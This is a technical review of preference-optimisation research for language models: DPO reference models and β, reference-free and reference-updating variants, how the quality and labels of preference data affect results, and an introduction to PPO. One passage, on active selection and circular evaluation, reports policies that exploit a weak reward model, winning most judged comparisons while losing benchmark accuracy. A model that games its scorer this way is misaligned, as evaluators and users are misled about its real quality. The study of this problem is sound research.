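$$\text{margin}=G_\theta-G_{\text{ref}},\qquad G=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out that the reference model contributes a constant offset to each pair. In the first section's worked example, the reference model's gap was 2 and the trained policy's was 7, so the margin was 5.

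In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider a pair for which the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, with a gap of −3. After some training, the policy's gap is −1, so the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one under the policy. The table gives the pair's weight in the gradient at β = 1 for this reference model and two others.

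| Reference's gap | Policy's gap | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.73 |
| +3 | −1 | −4 | 0.98 |

The policy is equally wrong in all three rows, but in the first row the pair has almost stopped affecting it. Yuan, Yu and colleagues call this premature satisfaction and see it as a mismatch between training and use, because a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities, without a reference model.

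Whether this is a flaw depends on the goal. The best RLHF policy adds the reward gap divided by β to the reference model's gap. If the reward gap is 2 and β is 1, that policy also ends at −1, so DPO should slow down there if the goal is to match it. Using β = 1 also exaggerates the effect. At β = 0.01, the three weights would be 0.495, 0.502 and 0.510, and the margin would have to reach 200 before the weight fell to 0.12.

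### How strong the constraint should be

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) were the first to systematically study the reference model's effects, in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained two SFT models on UltraFeedback for up to three passes and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They used each SFT model as its own reference, varied β, and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

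| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57% | 8.50% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 9.38% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 9.96% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 10.46% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 7.86% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | Collapsed |

The best values of β were 0.01 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 that the developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 had used for the same models. Halving β once or twice more made the answers much worse.

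The same runs cast some doubt on the importance of the mismatch. At β = 0.1, the Mistral policy gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 49.5% of held-out pairs. This share rose to 60.5% at β = 0.01 and 70.4% at β = 0.005, yet the answers were worse at 0.005 than at 0.01. A smaller β also drastically changed the probabilities of a few tokens. The probability of the token that ends a response fell the most, so the responses became longer.

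Later work has confirmed that small values of β tend to do best when the SFT model is the reference, but it has not confirmed the lower limit. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched values from 0.005 to 1 for four models, training for one pass over the data. The best values were between 0.005 and 0.05, and two models did best at 0.005, the value at which Tulu 2 had collapsed.

### Training without a reference model

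Liu and colleagues also removed the reference model from the DPO loss and changed nothing else, so a response's score became β log π. This is equivalent to using a reference model that gives every response the same probability, because the difference between its log probabilities for the two responses in a pair is then always zero. The KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses.

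With the best β for each loss, Mistral 7B scored 12.84% without a reference and 16.25% with one. The version without a reference ranked more held-out pairs correctly by its own probabilities, 69.7% against 60.5%, but its answers were twice as long as DPO's. A bias towards length in training may explain both the long answers and the lower score. A long response usually has a lower total probability than a short one, so without a reference, the chosen response tends to be furthest below the rejected one in probability when it is the longer of the two. The best β for this loss was 100, which gives a pair nearly full weight while the chosen response is less likely than the rejected one, and almost none afterwards. Training therefore probably concentrated on pairs with a longer chosen response.

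Practical methods without a reference model add something in its place. SimPO replaces the reference model's offset with a fixed target margin γ, and averaging over tokens removes most of this dependence on length. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) summarises SimPO's justification: average log-probability is closer to what matters when a model generates text. AlphaDPO keeps a reference model but adapts the target to both the policy and the reference. ORPO adds an SFT term on the chosen response. It scored 14.7% on AlpacaEval 2 in a setting comparable to Liu and colleagues'. That beats the published Zephyr model, trained with DPO at β = 0.1, but not DPO at β = 0.01, so ORPO's reported advantage over DPO depended on a poorly tuned baseline.

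SimPO often beats DPO on chat benchmarks, but it also changes the treatment of length and the target margin, so these results do not isolate the effect of the reference model. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B Instruct was less accurate after SimPO (45.4%) than after DPO (47.1%), and more overconfident. The comparison covers only one SimPO setting, so different tuning might close the gap.

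### Stronger reference models

If the reference model represents good behaviour, a better model might make a better reference. Liu and colleagues tested this by keeping the two SFT models as starting points and replacing only the reference. The table gives the best result over several values of β.

| Reference model | Its own win rate | Mistral 7B after DPO | Tulu 2 7B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
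| The SFT model itself | 7.57% / 8.50% | 16.25% (β = 0.01) | 10.46% (β = 0.02) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.55% | 20.25% (β = 1) | 7.85% (β = 1) |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.40% | 15.37% (β = 0.01) | 11.17% (β = 1) |

Each model did best with a reference from its own family (Tulu 2 is built on Llama 2). Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the policy, probably through a similar architecture or similar pretraining data. The reference and policy can use different tokenizers, as Llama 2 and Llama 3 do. But the evidence for requiring compatibility comes from four combinations of policy and reference, and Tulu 2's gain of 0.7 points is about the size of the benchmark's sampling error.

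The large gain for Mistral may be partly distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. At β = 10, a margin of 0.5 cuts a pair's weight to below 1%, so training on a pair nearly stops once the policy separates the two responses slightly more than the reference model does. The β = 10 run still reached 18.74%, more than any run that used the SFT model as the reference. The policy seems to have learned a good deal from the stronger model's probabilities that it had not learned from the labels alone.

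Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, found little need for the reference model to be compatible with the policy. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets, using seven reference models from five families. Six of the seven worked about equally well, and a single reference nearly always beat a mixture. They suggest that the reference model should serve only as a check on grammatical coherence and that the policy learns mostly from the preference data. However, they measured how well the policy ranked existing responses, not the quality of what it wrote. A ranking test could miss failures like the one in the earlier study, where Tulu 2 with the Mistral reference produced unusable text at β = 0.1 and below.

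### Correcting a reference that favours the wrong response

Better reference models do not remove premature satisfaction. Yuan, Yu and colleagues computed the gaps of three Llama 3 8B models on UltraFeedback, and even a model already trained with SimPO favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. Their correction, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), ignores the reference model's gap whenever it is negative:

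$$\text{margin}_{\text{HyPO}}=G_\theta-\max(0,\,G_{\text{ref}})$$

In the example above, this raises the pair's weight from 0.12 to 0.73. If the reference model already favours the chosen response, the loss is the same as DPO's.

In a controlled test, Llama 3 8B was trained with the HyPO and DPO losses from the same SFT checkpoint, which was also the reference model, with β = 0.01. The policy's own probabilities ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly after HyPO and 55.9% after DPO. The full HyPO method also uses a SimPO-trained reference model and requires an extra margin of 10 on every pair. The table shows the results of adding these changes one at a time.

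| Llama 3 8B | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% |
| HyPO's correction alone | 28.8% |
| With the SimPO-trained reference | 33.2% |
| With the extra margin | 34.7% |

Yuan, Yu and colleagues report that their full method achieves an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across four models and two benchmarks. On one model, the correction itself contributed 4.5 of the 10.4 points gained.

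HyPO's correction may work partly by changing how the loss treats length. The gaps use total log-probabilities, so they tend to be negative when the chosen response is longer. HyPO gives those pairs more weight, which could push the policy towards longer answers. The raw win rate rose by 6.6 points, more than the length-corrected win rate. The use of totals may also explain why a SimPO-trained model still has so many negative gaps, since SimPO compares averages per token. Repeating the test with averages per token would show how much of the win-rate gain remains.

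HyPO also assumes that the preference labels are correct. Yuan, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that if a label is wrong and the reference model correctly assigns the better response a higher probability, HyPO's loss pushes the policy harder towards the worse response than DPO's does.

### Updating the reference during training

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) propose updating the reference model as the policy trains. Their method, TR-DPO, has two versions. The hard update copies the policy into the reference model every τ steps. The soft update replaces the reference model's parameters after every step with a weighted average of the policy's parameters (weight α) and the old reference's (weight 1 − α).

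In theory, resetting the reference is the same as lowering β. If each round of training reaches its best policy, the formula from the first section multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β) in every round. After K rounds the policy is

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{K\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Five rounds at β = 0.1 therefore lead to the same policy as one run at β = 0.02. Any further advantage of the five rounds must come from the path training takes. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that as margins grow, the loss flattens, and a policy that has begun to lower the probability of chosen responses can no longer easily recover. A reset returns every margin to zero and every example's weight to 0.5.

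The experiments tested both versions on Llama 3 8B, with α = 0.8 and τ = 32, and applied the same updates to IPO. The win rates are length-corrected and come from AlpacaEval 2.

| | From an SFT checkpoint | From the Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3% | 43.5% |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7% | 42.8% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| TR-IPO, soft | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| TR-IPO, hard | 28.1% | 42.6% |

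The results for plain DPO and IPO come from the SimPO paper, whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues copied. Yuan, Yu and colleagues also found that TR-DPO beat DPO, by 31.8% to 24.3% for Llama 3 8B from an SFT checkpoint but only by 24.9% to 22.6% for Mistral 7B.

At α = 0.8 the reference model is almost identical to the current policy, so every margin stays near zero and every pair keeps a weight of about 0.5. The gradients of the DPO and IPO losses then differ almost only in overall scale, which would explain why the two soft versions did equally well on the Instruct model. Both losses are also close to the unweighted loss that made a summariser repeat "when" in the original DPO experiments. The Llama runs did not collapse, but the loss did little to keep the policy near its starting point. The learning rate and the length of training probably limited the policy's movement more than the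 loss did.

The evidence on drift is mixed. On a dialogue dataset, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that Pythia 2.8B gave better answers with TR-DPO than with DPO at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, especially at large divergences. When Lee and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on dialogues from the same source, TR-DPO moved further from the SFT model than DPO did, and it performed worse than their own method, ε-DPO, at the same divergence. The two teams used different models and different automatic judges.

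A theoretical result supports resetting the reference model in online reinforcement learning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the starting model gives the best response a probability of at least one in six. A basic policy-gradient method can still drive that probability almost to zero while the average reward rises, and then need exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this, because the penalty must be weak to let the policy improve enough, and a weak penalty counteracts the drop only after the probability is already close to zero. Regular resets allow a strong penalty in each round without limiting how much the policy can change over many rounds. The result does not apply directly to offline DPO, which trains on the chosen response even if the policy would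 rarely generate it.

### Reference models prepared from the same data

Pan and colleagues train a policy with DPO or SimPO, then use it as the reference model in a second run that trains the original SFT model with DPO on the same data. In ordinary DPO all pairs start with the same weight, but in this second run the pairs that the first policy learned to separate start with higher weights than those it failed to learn. At β = 0.05, a pair on which the first run reached a margin of 20 starts with a weight of 0.73, and a pair with a margin of −20 starts with 0.27.

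With a DPO-trained reference, the length-corrected win rate rose from 36.3% to 39.3% for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and from 52.2% to 53.3% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Extra training does not explain the Llama model's gain, since two passes of ordinary DPO gave it a win rate of 35.2%. Pan and colleagues also split UltraFeedback in half. When they trained the model on the first half, a reference trained on that same half raised the win rate from 11.6% to 13.9%, and a reference trained on the second half raised it to 12.9%. When they trained the model on the second half, neither reference changed the win rate by more than 0.2 points.

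Liu and colleagues had already tried the same procedure on Mistral 7B and gained only half a point, from 16.24% to 16.75%. Both teams found that the best β was usually larger with a trained reference. The theory of resets explains this, because the reference already includes the effect of the first run. For Llama 3.2 3B from an SFT checkpoint, the first run used β = 0.005 and the second 0.05. Their inverses add up to 220, so the two runs should ideally give the same result as a single run at β = 0.0045. The win rate still rose from 10.5% to 12.5%. Better weighting could be the reason, but 0.005 was also the lowest value in the search, so ordinary DPO might have improved with a smaller β.

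### Keeping or dropping the reference

The best argument for a fixed reference is the controlled comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which removing it lowered the win rate and doubled the length of the answers. A fixed reference also cancels much of the effect of length on total probability, and limits drift when the labels are unreliable. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that a reference model doubles the memory and forward passes DPO needs. This is less of a problem with a fixed reference because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a team can compute its outputs once, before training. A team can't do this if the reference keeps changing.

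SimPO does well without a reference model, and TR-DPO does well with one that barely constrains the policy. These results are an argument for dropping the reference model, because they suggest that correcting for length and stopping training early may provide some of its benefits more simply. A fair test would add only length averaging to the version of DPO without a reference, then tune β and the learning rate for both.

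Few experiments use a reference model that differs from the starting checkpoint. The main ones are the stronger references of Liu and colleagues, the seven references of Wu and Echarghaoui, the prepared references of Pan and colleagues and the SimPO-trained reference in HyPO. All of them change the reference while keeping the starting checkpoint fixed, and none does the reverse. Training two checkpoints against each of two reference models, with β tuned for all four combinations, would measure the effects of the checkpoint and the reference and show whether compatibility between them matters.

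## Experiments that change the preference data

Teams that build preference datasets often generate several responses to each prompt, score them with another model and pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version in which a judge model scored candidates from 1 to 10 and the best was paired with the worst. This method both improves the chosen response and widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so a good result doesn't show which change mattered.

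### Varying chosen and rejected responses separately

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, separated the two. They started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model built on Llama 3.1, and collected five responses to each prompt, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. One series of runs kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, while the other kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three seeds. The SFT model scored 12.7%.

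| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best / low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best / medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best / high | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High / worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium / worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low / worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, replacing the best chosen response with a low-quality one lowered performance by 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected response with a high-quality one lowered it by only 2.9. Both swaps narrow the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the gap alone cannot explain why the first did more harm.

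A second experiment held the gap between chosen and rejected responses roughly constant. With a gap of about 3.5 on the reward model's scale, the dataset with better chosen responses led to a win rate of 33.0%, against 24.3% for the other. With a gap of about 1.4, the win rates were 28.4% and 21.3%. When only the rejected responses changed, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised it by 0.8.

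Pan, Cai and colleagues conclude that DPO works mainly by teaching the model what good chosen responses look like. Their conclusion is supported by the result of plain SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses, which reached 35.8%, almost as much as DPO on pairs of the best and worst responses. When the chosen responses are this much better than the model's own, imitation seems to account for most of the gain.

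*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result with the same SFT model but a different scorer, Llama 3.1 70B, which rated responses from 0 to 9. It compared pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 with pairs whose chosen response scored at most 6, matching the two groups on the score gap between chosen and rejected responses. Training on the high-scoring pairs gave results that were 9.35 points better on average, and 17.1 points better on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. But preferring high scores added only 1.4 points when it was one step in building up a full recipe, where the high-scoring pairs replaced ordinary data rather than data chosen for its low scores.

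The AIR experiments also favoured a moderate gap. Pairs two or three points apart beat pairs one point apart by 1.29 on average, and pairs at least four points apart by 5.42. Pan, Cai and colleagues, however, found that the widest gap did best on AlpacaEval. Their runs all used the same prompts, whereas the AIR team sorted pairs by gap, which probably changed the mix of prompts too.

### Weak responses that improve a stronger model

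Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by training on responses worse than its own, which should not happen if the quality of the chosen responses sets the limit. They propose that the difference in quality within a pair, which they call the delta, is enough for DPO to learn from.

The simplest test defines quality as the number of bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. The number of headings in the chosen responses did not limit how many the model learned to write, though 81 is far more than anyone would want.

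The large-scale test used Tülu 3 8B SFT again. One small model wrote every chosen response, an even smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one, and no judge checked which was better. The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
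| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several larger models | 63.0 |

Some of the gain from the Qwen 3B pairs may be ordinary imitation, because Qwen 3B solved 63% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, while Tülu solved 31%. Imitation is a less likely explanation for the gain from the Llama pairs. Llama 3B scored slightly lower than Tülu at school mathematics (75.7% against 76.0%), yet training on these pairs raised Tülu's score to 81.5%.

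A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues helps to explain this. If one source writes the chosen responses with distribution π_w and another independently writes the rejected ones with distribution π_l, a tabular policy minimises the DPO loss at

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

They note that with β = 1 and rejected responses from the reference model, the result is π_w, and they consider it unreasonable to expect responses much better than the chosen ones. But the same formula allows this in other cases. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer. The student is right 60% of the time, the writer of the chosen responses 30% and the writer of the rejected ones 20%. The ratio π_w/π_l is 1.5 for the right answer and 0.875 for the wrong one, so at β = 1 the student's odds of being right rise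 from 1.5 to 2.57, or a 72% chance. The student improves even though both writers are much worse than it is, and a smaller β would increase the improvement.

Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, where a model is a vector and its accuracy depends on the angle between that vector and the true one. Let α be the cosine of that angle for the student (α₀), the better teacher (α_c) and the worse teacher (α_r). Let e be the part of each model's unit vector at right angles to the truth, which represents its errors. Training on the difference between the teachers can improve the student if

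$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal. With teachers at 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.15 for a student at 0.5 and 0.02 for a student at 0.95, so a better student has less to gain. The right side is large when the better teacher shares more of the student's errors than the worse one does. In high dimensions, unrelated errors are almost always nearly at right angles, which makes this term small. Language models trained on mostly the same text may well share errors, so this part of the proof is harder to apply to them.

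### Whether the two findings conflict

Neither the starting model nor the benchmark explains the disagreement. All three studies trained the same SFT checkpoint, and training on Qwen 3B responses raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.2% to 36.1%, about as much as the best responses did in the other study, though Geng and colleagues used over six times as many prompts. Qwen 3B itself scored 17.8%.

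"Weak" means different things in these studies, however. GPT-4o gave the Qwen 3B responses an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the chosen responses in the original Tülu data. The Qwen 3B responses were therefore decent, whereas the low-scoring pairs in the AIR experiments contained answers that the scorer considered mediocre or worse. When Geng and colleagues took the chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B, a model far below Tülu's level, the gain shrank to 2.1 points. The studies therefore agree that poor chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve.

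The two studies differ on whether improving the chosen responses still helps once they are as good as the student's. Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and found that it made little difference. Widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses helped until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. Pan, Cai and colleagues found continued improvement, but mostly on AlpacaEval. Moving from high to best chosen responses on UltraFeedback added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval and an average of only 0.8 on their four other benchmarks. This is compatible with the plateau Geng and colleagues found, because they averaged over eleven benchmarks.

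In the Qwen experiments, training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's responses over the 32B or 14B model's made it worse. This still conflicts directly with the gain from the best/high pairs, which raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7% to 33.6%, because the Qwen pairs were similar: both responses were strong and close in quality. Both responses in the Qwen pairs lost probability during training, so Geng and colleagues suspect that it made good behaviour less likely.

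Wrong labels may be the better explanation. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the gap between two models from the gap between the two responses in a particular pair. A reward model picked the better response in each best/high pair, but the Qwen pairs were labelled by model size, and a 32B model must often write a better answer than a 72B one. For the 3B and 1.5B models, labelling by size matched GPT-4o's choice 80.5% of the time. Relabelling the 72B and 32B responses pair by pair would test this explanation. If the harm disappeared, wrong labels caused it, and if it didn't, the similarity of the responses would be the next explanation to test.

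Even a clear gap in ability between the two models that supply the responses doesn't guarantee an improvement. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that a stronger student did not improve when trained to prefer a 7B search model's responses to those of its 3B sibling. The paper also checked size-based labels against known answers in seven other sources of pairs. Only 18% to 24% of the pairs could be ranked this way, mostly because both responses were wrong in the rest. Among the pairs that could be ranked, the size-based label was correct at least 84% of the time for search tasks, but only about 66% of the time for reasoning.

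### Prompts

Response quality depends partly on the prompt. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) graded 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts for qualities such as clarity and completeness, then sampled several responses to each. Better prompts raised the reward of both the best and the worst responses. This complicates the AIR result, because a dataset of high-scoring pairs probably also contains better prompts.

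Lee, Lee and Chang then repaired weak prompts. If either of two sampled responses scored below a threshold, GPT-4o criticised the prompt and rewrote it, up to three times. DPO on the repaired data gave Llama 3 8B a length-corrected win rate of 18.8%, up from 11.9% with the original prompts. The win rate for Mistral 7B rose less, from 13.0% to 14.6%. Filtering the Llama data by reward instead lowered the win rate to 9.0%. The benefit varied in online training. After three rounds, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 18.4% to 25.5% in a pipeline that labelled pairs by implicit reward, but fell from 11.8% to 11.5% in one that used a reward model.

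Two studies disagree about which prompts to keep. He and colleagues scored responses from five different models and found that prompts with a low variance in scores worked best, by 4.6 points on Arena-Hard. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, found the opposite. They sampled responses from a single model and measured the variance, over pairs of responses, of the predicted preference

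$$\mathrm{PVar}(x)=\mathrm{Var}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)\big]$$

Training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points in length-corrected win rate.

Low variance within one model often means its answers are nearly identical, which gives DPO little to learn from. Low variance across five models can still leave a useful gap between the best and worst answers. For example, scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 6 have a variance of about 1, well inside the low group in the AIR experiments, but the top and bottom answers are three points apart. Both results are therefore consistent with moderate gaps working best.

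Guo and colleagues justify their measure by proving that DPO's gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's variance. This means that a model can't learn much from prompts with almost no variance, but not that it learns something useful from high-variance prompts. Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance led to a win rate of 34.3%, against 32.5% for the full dataset. The main comparison doesn't include training on a random 10% of prompts, so the shorter run may have helped as much as the choice of prompts.

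### Label errors

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked the labels of five public datasets against an independent reward model. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, which contains only code, where errors are easier to spot. *PLC-DPO* (2026) used another reward model and found that it disagreed with the labels on 22.9% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

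This doesn't mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and many disputed pairs probably contain two responses of similar quality. The reward model can also be mistaken.

How much wrong labels matter depends on whether they are random. If a fraction ε of labels flip at random, a true preference of p appears in the data as

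$$p' = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon$$

If 20% of labels are flipped at random (ε = 20%), a true preference of 88% appears as 73%, so the better response is still preferred. The log-odds fall from 2 to 1, which halves DPO's target margin, much as doubling β would. Errors that follow a pattern are worse. If labellers choose the longer response whenever they are unsure, the data contains a preference for length that collecting more labels will not remove. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows in simulations that flips which depend on a response's features can turn DPO's solution in the wrong direction. Giving suspect pairs less weight, as the paper proposes, reduced the error in direction only from 0.591 to 0.566.

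Removing suspect pairs is not enough to make a good dataset. Djuhera and colleagues first filtered the five datasets into one mixture, keeping only pairs with good prompts, high-scoring chosen responses and labels that agreed with the reward model's scores. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.2 over fourteen benchmarks when trained on this mixture and 54.0 when trained on TuluDPO, the best single dataset. The filters had removed many reasoning and information-seeking prompts. When the team added back 20,000 pairs, mostly mathematics and code, the average rose to 56.0, and the dataset was still 30% smaller than TuluDPO.

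### Pairs that are too difficult

A pair can have a good prompt and a correct label and still be hard for a particular model to learn. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded when each of 300 held-out pairs first became reliably separable during DPO. The pairs became separable in a very similar order across models, random seeds and training subsets. Because tracking every step takes a lot of compute, they then measured a pair's difficulty by its loss under models trained on other data.

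Four models all did better when trained without the most difficult preference pairs. On UltraFeedback, training on the easiest half raised the length-corrected win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B. Finding the easiest half required training six extra models, each on half the data.

Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. The best share of the data to keep rose with model size, from 64% for a 3B Qwen model to 81% for a 14B one. Flipping the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs did not help, so they concluded that mislabelling was not the main cause. But that test only rules out the possibility that most of these labels were wrong. If half were wrong, half would still be wrong after flipping, so the difficult pairs could still be noise.

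Length may also be involved. The selected data made responses longer, and Mistral's raw win rate rose by 16.4 points, more than its length-corrected win rate did. If a model quickly learns to prefer long responses, pairs with a short chosen response will look difficult, and removing them will strengthen the bias toward length.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends the reverse, keeping pairs with a small implicit reward gap because they produce larger gradients. Wrong labels also produce large gradients, so gradient size alone is a poor basis for choosing pairs. The two recommendations may overlap for pairs of intermediate difficulty. Gao and colleagues found that keeping only the easiest pairs also hurt results, and a model learns little more from pairs it has already separated widely.

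### Active selection and circular measures of quality

In online DPO, a team can choose which of the model's new responses to label, and active selection looks for the most informative ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that picks the prompts on which the model is least certain, then the pairs with the largest implicit reward gap. Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, it gave no consistent advantage in win rate over random choice, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did help Gemma 2B, a fragile model. With random selection, some of its harmlessness runs collapsed and its average benchmark accuracy fell by about 10 points, while with active selection its accuracy barely changed. The paper tested only one selection method, and others might do better.

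The experiments also show the danger of using the same reward model to label the preference pairs and judge the results. When that model was small and weak, some policies won over 90% of comparisons with the SFT model while losing more than 10 points of benchmark accuracy.

Most of the evidence on response quality has a milder form of this problem. A reward model rates which responses are high-quality, and another language model judges whether the trained model's answers are better. If both favor long, confident or neatly formatted text, training on "high-quality" responses will raise the win rate even when the answers are no more correct. In the UltraFeedback runs of Pan, Cai and colleagues, raising the quality of the chosen responses from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval but 1.1 on school mathematics and 0.9 on following exact instructions. It also added 3.4 points on a test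 of general knowledge and 6.1 on one of truthfulness, which suggests that the reward model's scores measure more than style.

The choice of scorer also matters, and a scorer that does better on a standard test of reward models can produce less useful labels. He and colleagues compared a specialised reward model, which had scored 94.3 on such a test, with Llama 3.1 70B, which had scored 84.0. DPO models trained on Llama's labels scored 1.4 points higher on average.

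The experiment with bold headings avoids circular evaluation because a program can count headings. Mathematics problems with checkable steps would also avoid it, while testing a skill that matters. A team could vary the number of correct steps in the chosen and rejected responses independently, keep the prompts and response lengths fixed, and grade the trained model on new problems, without using a judge at any stage.

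## Experiments on reward models and reinforcement learning

DPO uses no reinforcement learning and no separate reward model that the policy could exploit, so it avoids many of RLHF's settings.

### One PPO step

In each PPO step, the policy writes a response to every prompt in a batch. Each token's reward is its KL penalty, plus the reward model's score if the token is the last one:

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}+\begin{cases}r(x,y) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

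The critic estimates the reward still to come before each token, V_t. The advantage A_t measures how much better things went than the critic expected. Without discounting of later rewards, it is

$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda A_{t+1},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

where V and A are zero after the last token. At λ = 1 the advantage uses all the rewards that actually followed, and at λ = 0 it relies on the critic's next estimate. The table works through a three-token response with a score of 1 and β = 0.1.

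| Token | Log ratio to reference | Reward | Critic's estimate | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The policy then takes several gradient steps to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(w_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_t,1-c,1+c)\,A_t\big)\big],\qquad w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

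where π_old is the policy that wrote the responses. Suppose a token had a probability of 30% at that point and c = 0.2. If its advantage is positive, it stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 36%, and if its advantage is negative, once it drops below 24%. Clipping therefore limits movement away from a very recent policy, while the KL penalty limits movement away from the original one.

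Each part of the step has its own settings.

| Part | Settings |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Batch size, temperature, maximum length |
| Scoring | Normalisation of scores, treatment of unfinished responses |
| KL penalty | β, or a target divergence |
| Advantage | Discount, λ, the critic's starting weights and learning rate |
| Update | Clipping range c, learning rate, passes over each batch |

The target divergence is for runs that, as Lambert notes, adjust the strength of the penalty during training.

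### Implementation details

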